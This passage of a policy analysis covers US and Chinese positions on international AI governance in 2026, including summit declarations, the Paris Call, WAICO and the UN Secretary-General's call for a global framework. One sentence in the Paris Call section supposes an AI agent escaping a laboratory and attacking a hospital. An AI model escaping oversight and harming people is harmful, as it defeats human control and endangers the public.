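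A year later in New Delhi, the United States did sign the summit declaration, which was voluntary and general enough for more than 80 countries to support. The American delegation also used the summit to sell technology. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," meaning everything from chips to models. The Trump administration evidently objects more to texts that might lead to regulation than to signing international texts at all.

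China has been more cautious about military AI than about civilian AI. In Seoul, it declined to endorse a text that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, yet Xi affirmed much the same principle with Biden two months later. China may have preferred to make the promise directly to the United States, or objected to something else in a long document. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles on military AI. Bessent has since said that Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in major military decisions, which would again be a bilateral promise rather than a multilateral one.

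Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China had agreed in September to set up an incident channel between themselves, but neither joined this wider group, even though an AI agent that escapes a laboratory in either country could just as easily attack a hospital in Canada.

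### Does American absence help Beijing?

At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, but said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management (EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). His administration had explained its reasoning in June, when Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. He said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Axios reported that 35 countries had signed the declaration.

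Critics think this position lets China set the rules. Basu argues that Beijing can more easily spread norms that favour state control as Washington withdraws from international bodies and cuts its technology diplomats. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, expect the spread of Chinese standards to make it easier for Chinese companies to export their models and more expensive for American companies to sell abroad. After Trump said in September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted his position even with Xi's.

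The critics are probably right about influence, but China has had few rules to write so far. WAICO is not yet in force, and the new UN bodies have no power to regulate. The loss to the United States is small for now, but it would grow if WAICO's members adopted common technical standards and promoted them at the UN, which both Basu and Magliveras consider possible. American companies would then have to meet standards that no American had helped to draft.

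The administration's own aims also seem to require it to attend. Its AI Action Plan calls for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, which is difficult to do from outside them. In New Delhi the United States took part and signed a voluntary text while still opposing global regulation. Doing the same at the UN would let it argue against political censorship in AI standards and press China to carry out its own proposals on shared safety tests. The administration could reply that voluntary texts tend to become the basis for binding ones, and that its presence would lend authority to a process it wants to fail.

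On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. China says it favours a framework under the UN, but it has not said that it would let independent inspectors into Chinese laboratories. Trump had rejected global regulation on 19 November. Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline with both governments.
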